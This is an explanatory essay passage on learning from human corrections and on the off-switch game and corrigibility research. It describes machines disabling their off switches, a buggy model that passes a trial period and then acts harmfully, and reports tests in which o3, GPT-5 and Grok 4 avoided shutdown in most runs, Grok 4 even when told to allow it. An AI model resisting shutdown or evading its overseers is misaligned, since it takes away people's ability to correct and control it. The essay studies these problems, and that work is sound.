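It is unclear how much of this came from the takeovers. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved their output by 50% over two rounds without any takeovers. Amin and colleagues think takeovers are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes, because interrupting a robot is disruptive, the quality of the corrections varies, and takeovers do little to teach the robot to work faster.

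In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the experience of 16 two-armed robots, with occasional human takeovers, and it averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model that matches the company's earlier specialist models and can also learn from spoken advice. People talked a robot through using an air fryer step by step, and the company then trained a higher-level model on those instructions so that the robot could do the task without a coach. The company also reports that adding data from its partner Weave to the early training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry.

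The largest of these experiments suggests that human takeovers can improve a robot only up to a point. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested robots on five tasks, such as folding a shirt and packing a phone into its box.

| Training so far | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Demonstrations, then takeovers | 81.0% |
| The same, then the robots' own successful attempts | 97.3% |

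People operating the robots remotely succeeded about 81% of the time, so training on takeovers brought the robots up to their operators' level. Adding more robots did not keep improving the results, perhaps because the operators could not watch them all. Training on takeovers from a single robot sometimes gave worse results than training on demonstrations alone, possibly because the model learned one operator's habits.

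In the last stage, people supplied no corrective actions. The robots copied their successful attempts and gave extra weight to moments that resembled the seconds before a failure. This worked best with many robots. On phone packing, training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, while training with eight lowered it. People still reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. If an operator wrongly passes a badly packed box, that attempt becomes an example for the whole fleet.

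### When the log agrees with the machine

That kind of error is especially likely when the person judging has already seen the machine's answer. Suppose a model decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects five of the errors and leaves every right answer alone. If the reviewer's decisions are logged as the truth, the model appears to be 95% accurate when it is 90% accurate, and the reviewer appears to be perfect. The five missed errors go back into the training data as correct answers.

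| Errors the reviewer catches, out of 10 | Accuracy according to the log | True accuracy | Wrong labels for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 10 |

The model looks better when the reviewer catches fewer errors, so a manager who relies on the log could easily conclude that the model no longer needs much review.

Retraining helps at first. A new model that reproduced the log exactly would be wrong on five cases in 100 instead of ten. But the reviewer had already missed those five errors once and would probably miss them again. The model would then appear 100% accurate in the log, and further retraining would have nothing to correct.

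*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar mix of benefit and harm when a model was retrained on both people's labels and its own. The model became more accurate but also more biased, so anyone who tracked only its accuracy would have missed the bias.

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome as well as the label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines how doctors who act on imperfect predictions alter the data that later models learn from. For example, an intensive-care program wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies early, and the record makes the false alarm look correct. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) shows that repeated updates can eventually leave a model predicting its own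 earlier outputs. Various learning techniques failed to prevent this, because the wrong labels follow a pattern and do not cancel out as random mistakes might.

Accurate predictions can also distort the data used to retrain a model. If a program correctly warns that a patient may die and doctors save the patient, the record shows someone with alarming symptoms who survived. A retrained model may then give those symptoms less weight. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, and HealthDay (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9 to 39% in specificity after retraining. One program can also distort the data for another. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that a tool that prevents sepsis also prevents some of the deaths sepsis would have caused, which affects the data for a model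 that predicts death.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the log has no outcome for a decision. A judge deciding on bail can find out whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a detained one would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain "selective labels", a term from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues for outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions.

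Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and eight of them fail to return, a failure rate of 10%. If the judge had released all 100, anywhere from 8 to 28 could have failed to return, depending on the 20 who stayed in jail. Using 10% for everyone assumes that those 20 resemble the other 80, but the judge presumably detained them for a reason.

A judge's reason for a decision may not appear in the data, for example if the defendant said something worrying in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and offers a way to calculate a range of possible results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only a range when the judge knows more than the algorithm. A single figure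 would be more convenient, but to get one, analysts have to assume that the recorded facts account for who was released and that some defendants of every type were released.

Child-welfare hotlines have the same gap, because some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for calls that staff choose to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023). If all staff dismiss a certain kind of call, a model has no outcome data for those calls and has to extrapolate from others (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018).

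One approach is to use experts' decisions as training labels where the experts reliably agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining these decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results in all its simulations except those designed around the method's known weakness. But experts can agree because they share a prejudice, which the model would then copy.

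Cursor's Tab model has a milder form of the problem. When it withholds a suggestion, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted it, so a model that starts withholding too many gets little evidence of its mistake.

### Getting better feedback, and what it costs

A blind second reading is the most direct way to find out how often a reviewer merely follows the machine. Another person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points would take roughly 860 cases, or 72 hours of work at five minutes each. Blind readers also make mistakes, so somebody has to settle the disagreements, and two people with the same training may make the same mistake without noticing.

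Random audits investigate fewer cases more thoroughly. In the example of 100 cases, the person and the machine agreed on 95, and both were wrong on five of those. At that rate, an audit of 200 agreed cases would find about ten or eleven errors that the ordinary log records as successes. The sample has to include cases where the machine was confident. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of people who check image labels, warns that reviewers may stop inspecting anything the system has not marked as uncertain.

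An audit of selective labels has to change some decisions, because studying the file more carefully will not reveal an outcome that never happened. Cursor could show a few suggestions that its model would normally withhold, and the only harm would be some annoyance. A child-welfare office could investigate a random sample of the calls it would otherwise dismiss, but this would put innocent families through an investigation. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but it can sometimes compare judges, since a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would detain. This works only if both judges see similar defendants, and it does not help with defendants whom every judge detains.

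Another option is to rely on outcomes the reviewer does not control, such as cancers diagnosed between breast screenings. Such outcomes take time to appear, and some still depend on the treatment a patient received. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could limit the contamination. A hospital would then have to record which predictions its doctors acted on. It would also lose data about the sickest patients, since they are most likely to trigger a warning.

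A log of corrections is more useful if it records why a person overruled the machine. For example, a system might flag a benefits claimant's large bank deposit, and a reviewer might reject the flag because the money was three months of back wages. If the log records only "flag rejected", a retrained model may learn to ignore large deposits. With the reason attached, developers can see that the model lacked information and that its rule about deposits may be sound. They could add payroll records to its data or send such cases to a caseworker.

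If caseworkers must explain every disagreement but can agree with one click, they have an incentive to agree. At two minutes per explanation, a caseworker who rejects 20 flags a day spends 40 minutes typing. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals as well would reduce this incentive, but it would add to everyone's work. Some of the reasons will still be inaccurate, because people often decide first and work out the explanation afterwards.

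## The off-switch game: when a machine should let a person overrule it

A machine that learns from people's corrections builds an estimate of what they want. As the estimate improves, the machine gains less from letting someone correct it again. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of this problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a machine that serves a person has a reason to let that person switch it off.

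A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a machine that can give up some of its reward to disable its off switch. Doing so increases its expected reward if the expected loss from being switched off is larger. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed to make machines corrigible by leaving them uncertain about their goal.

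### How the game works

The machine is considering a single action, which is worth some amount *U* to the person. *U* can be positive or negative. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine's aim is to get the person as much value as possible, so the two have no conflict of interest. The machine can do one of three things:

- act without asking, which gives the person *U*
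- switch itself off, which gives the person 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, for *U*, or switches the machine off, for 0

A person who always chooses rightly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Proposing is therefore worth the expected value of the larger of *U* and 0, or E[max(*U*, 0)], while acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, proposing is never worth less than acting or switching off. It beats acting by the average loss that the person prevents, and switching off by the average gain that the person allows. Both amounts are above zero whenever the machine thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is 99% sure which.

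Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the bad cases. If the person errs with probability *e*, they allow a share 1 − *e* of the good cases and a share *e* of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. The second column below shows what happens once the machine has learned more about the person's goals and is 95% sure the action is good.

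| | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask a person who errs with probability *e* | 6 − 10*e* | 9.5 − 10*e* |
| Asking beats acting while *e* is below | 0.4 | 0.05 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, this is the accuracy rule for passing scans to doctors, under which asking is worthwhile as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine. A person who errs 10% of the time is worth asking in the first column (5 against 2) but not in the second (8.5 against 9). The person's judgment is equally good in both columns, but in the second the machine has learned more about what the person wants, so it has less reason to ask.

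The size of the possible loss matters too. If the action in the second column could do 100 points of harm instead of 10, acting would be worth 4.5 and asking 9.5 − 14.5*e*, so asking would be better as long as *e* stayed below about 0.34. So even a confident machine has good reason to ask before taking an action that could do great harm, provided it has detected the danger.

### People who make mistakes

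Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't tell when something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

For less extreme cases, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is the mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β at 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only 12% of the time. If the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

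σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *s* is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if the overruling came at random, like lightning cutting the power. The first term is the value of the information in the person's choice. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and disappears if the person's choice has nothing to do with *U*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any kind of human error.

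In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person got the most value when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the machine more likely to ask but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

The single error rate in the table also combines two kinds of mistake, approving bad actions and stopping good ones, which have different effects. When the machine is 95% sure its action is good, asking a supervisor who approves everything is worth 9, the same as acting without asking. Such a supervisor provides no protection, but gives the machine no reason to avoid asking. Asking a supervisor who catches every bad action is worse than acting if that supervisor also stops more than about 5% of good ones. A confident machine's reason to avoid its supervisor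 therefore comes mainly from needless stops.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from an imperfect person. A robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and acts on those preferences, does better on average than one that follows each order literally, but to do so it must sometimes disobey. The gain is eventually largest with the least rational people, although the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are less informative.

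That result assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did much less harm. They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying. For now, they advise that robots should "err on the side of obedience".

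### When the machine's model is wrong

Ryan Carey objects that people most need an off switch when something in the machine has gone wrong, and the faulty part may be the one meant to make it obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

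The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases this causes the loss of 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the machine calculates that obeying it would lower the payoff. If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that disobeys. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

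Hard-coding the off switch fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it shut itself down even when it works properly. A reward just large enough to make it indifferent to being shut down is fragile, because the machine will still avoid the switch for a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. A machine whose code treats a good action and a bad one as the same would appear to predict the person's orders perfectly. After the trial, it could choose the bad action every time.

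Even a machine without bugs may stop asking if people's answers are slightly unreliable. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines a digital assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. It assigns equal probability to every value of the booking from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that the owner would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the owner's answer is reliable. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

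Asking gives the assistant information but also commits it to the answer. If it could listen and then choose freely, listening would never make it worse off, but it might hear "no" and book anyway. Neth adds that some machines might avoid even free information, such as those that give special weight to the worst case or can't be sure of updating their beliefs correctly. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down people's goals correctly. If Neth is right, they must instead give the machine the right initial probabilities for those goals, which may be just as hard.

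Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong, so it should make a machine take rare disasters more seriously. Suppose a machine puts the chance of disaster at 1%, and people are 50 times as likely to demand a stop when a disaster is coming. After such a demand, its estimate should rise to about 34%, which is plenty of reason to stop if the machine cares about the people affected. Thorstad notes that being imperfectly aligned with human wishes is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

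The disagreement is mostly about which errors to expect. Thorstad's reply works for a machine that understands people roughly correctly but is overconfident about one action, not for Carey's machine, which values the disaster itself. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later proved that a machine of this general type shuts down properly under four conditions. Two of them are that the person never requests a needless shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person has observed, and few workplaces would meet either.

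Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their game is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, use them to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself. Critics call the general problem "fully updated deference", because a machine that has learned all it can has no more reason to defer. Defenders reply that this is fine if the machine has learned the right goal. But if the goals it considered never included the right one, more evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one, and it will treat people's attempts to stop it as mistakes.

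### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that a machine may be right not to ask even a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the deletion program is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

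| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the program from being asked. Running the program has an average value of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who refuses, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who agrees. The average value of this strategy is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does better by running legacy programs without asking and asking only about modern ones. The person can then infer that any program the machine asks about is modern, and refuses only if they have version 1.0. This raises the average value to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

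If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the machine ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the whole number, the machine ran one type of program without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33. More communication between the two sides can also make the machine ask less. Garber and colleagues caution that a higher payoff may not be better overall, because no payoff table includes everything a person cares about.

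Two later models account for the burden of supervision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves out uncertainty about goals and examines how to use limited human attention. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both sides have private information, and both asking and checking reduce the payoff. In its off-switch example, the machine should ask only when its own information looks bad. If it asks every time, the person can't tell good proposals from bad ones, and will either approve them all, which makes asking pointless, or stop some good ones.

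### What the game leaves out

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to three assumptions can remove the machine's reason to defer. The assumptions are that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that asking has no downside. In the worked example, asking a perfect judge gains 4 points when the machine is 60% sure and half a point when it is 95% sure. A one-point loss from delay would therefore be worth accepting in the first case but not the second, and in missile defence the loss can be far larger.

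The game also treats the person's error rate as fixed, so it leaves out the fatigue that people supervising coding agents seem to suffer. A machine that weighs each question separately may ask so many that the person tires and makes more mistakes.

Switching off is always worth 0 in the original game, even when stopping is dangerous. Garber and colleagues instead give inaction its own payoff in each situation.

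A press of the switch is harder to interpret when several people are involved. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one person and −6 to another, and the second person stops it. The machine can infer that the action is bad for that person, but not that it is bad overall, since the total is +4. It also cannot decide whose objection should count by learning their preferences more accurately. Somebody has to settle who holds decision authority before the machine can learn anything useful from a press of the switch.

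It is also unclear how well the game describes the AI systems people use. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's models obviously corresponds to calculating expected value. Thorstad discusses a test of how models respond to shutdown, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems, then warned them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

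The first notice gave no reason for the shutdown, so the models could have treated it as an obstacle to the task, much like lightning in the game. Thorstad takes the results as evidence that clear requests usually work. That conclusion is reasonable for those models, all from 2025, but the task was harmless and the models had little to gain by resisting.

### A power to overrule that does not depend on the machine

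In the off-switch game, the person decides only if the machine chooses to ask, so the machine has the more important power. Some researchers would instead require the machine to let the person overrule it, regardless of its estimates.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and only then doing its task. The task reward is capped so that it can never outweigh the other aims. For example, if the task can earn at most 10 points and disabling the switch loses 100, the machine will leave the switch alone whether it is 60% or 95% sure of its plan. Nayebi proves that this works in a version of Garber's game and extends the guarantee to several rounds. The machine still has to recognise correctly what counts as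 disabling the switch, and Carey's sign error shows how a mistake in such code could make the safeguard fail.

Carey would put the power to stop the machine in a small, separate module whose code programmers could check rigorously. The module would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove the module, and that problem is unsolved.

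Another approach is to make the machine indifferent to how long it runs. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. A possible remedy is to train machines to prefer one outcome to another only when both last equally long, so that they have no reason to extend their own operation. Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of value. Suppose a machine can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. If it chooses the length at random, it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary machine would get 100.

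Developers can also train a machine to defer without having it calculate whether it should. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference a stable habit. But this approach offers no proof that the habit will hold in situations unlike those in training.

### What each view gives up

A fixed rule that makes the machine ask loses value whenever the machine is right and the person is wrong. In the worked example, where the machine is 95% sure and the person errs 10% of the time, asking reduces the expected value from 9 to 8.5. A conditional rule lets the machine act, but this loses more if the machine's estimate is wrong. If the real chance that the action is good is 60%, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. The fixed rule loses 0.5 when the estimate is right and gains 3 when it is wrong,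 so it does better on average if the chance of such an error is above one in seven.

A perfectly calibrated machine would have included that chance in its estimate, so the estimate would have been below 95% and the machine would have asked without any rule. The case for a fixed rule therefore depends on the designers having doubts that the machine's estimate leaves out, such as a possible bug in the code that produces it. Designers of a new system should nearly always have some such doubts.

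A fixed rule can deal with the toddler in the car by giving the switch to a parent. The car then doesn't have to estimate how sensible its passenger is, because people have decided in advance who may overrule it. Such a rule is harder to rely on when the authorised person is drunk, under threat or mistaken.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but they also accept that people should sometimes refuse to tolerate its disobedience. One way to combine these ideas is to let a machine refuse an order to act but never an authorised order to stop. A household robot could then refuse to mix dangerous cleaning products, but its owner could still switch it off. This works where stopping is safe. On a motorway, "stop" would have to mean pulling over, and the car would need some control over when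 and where.
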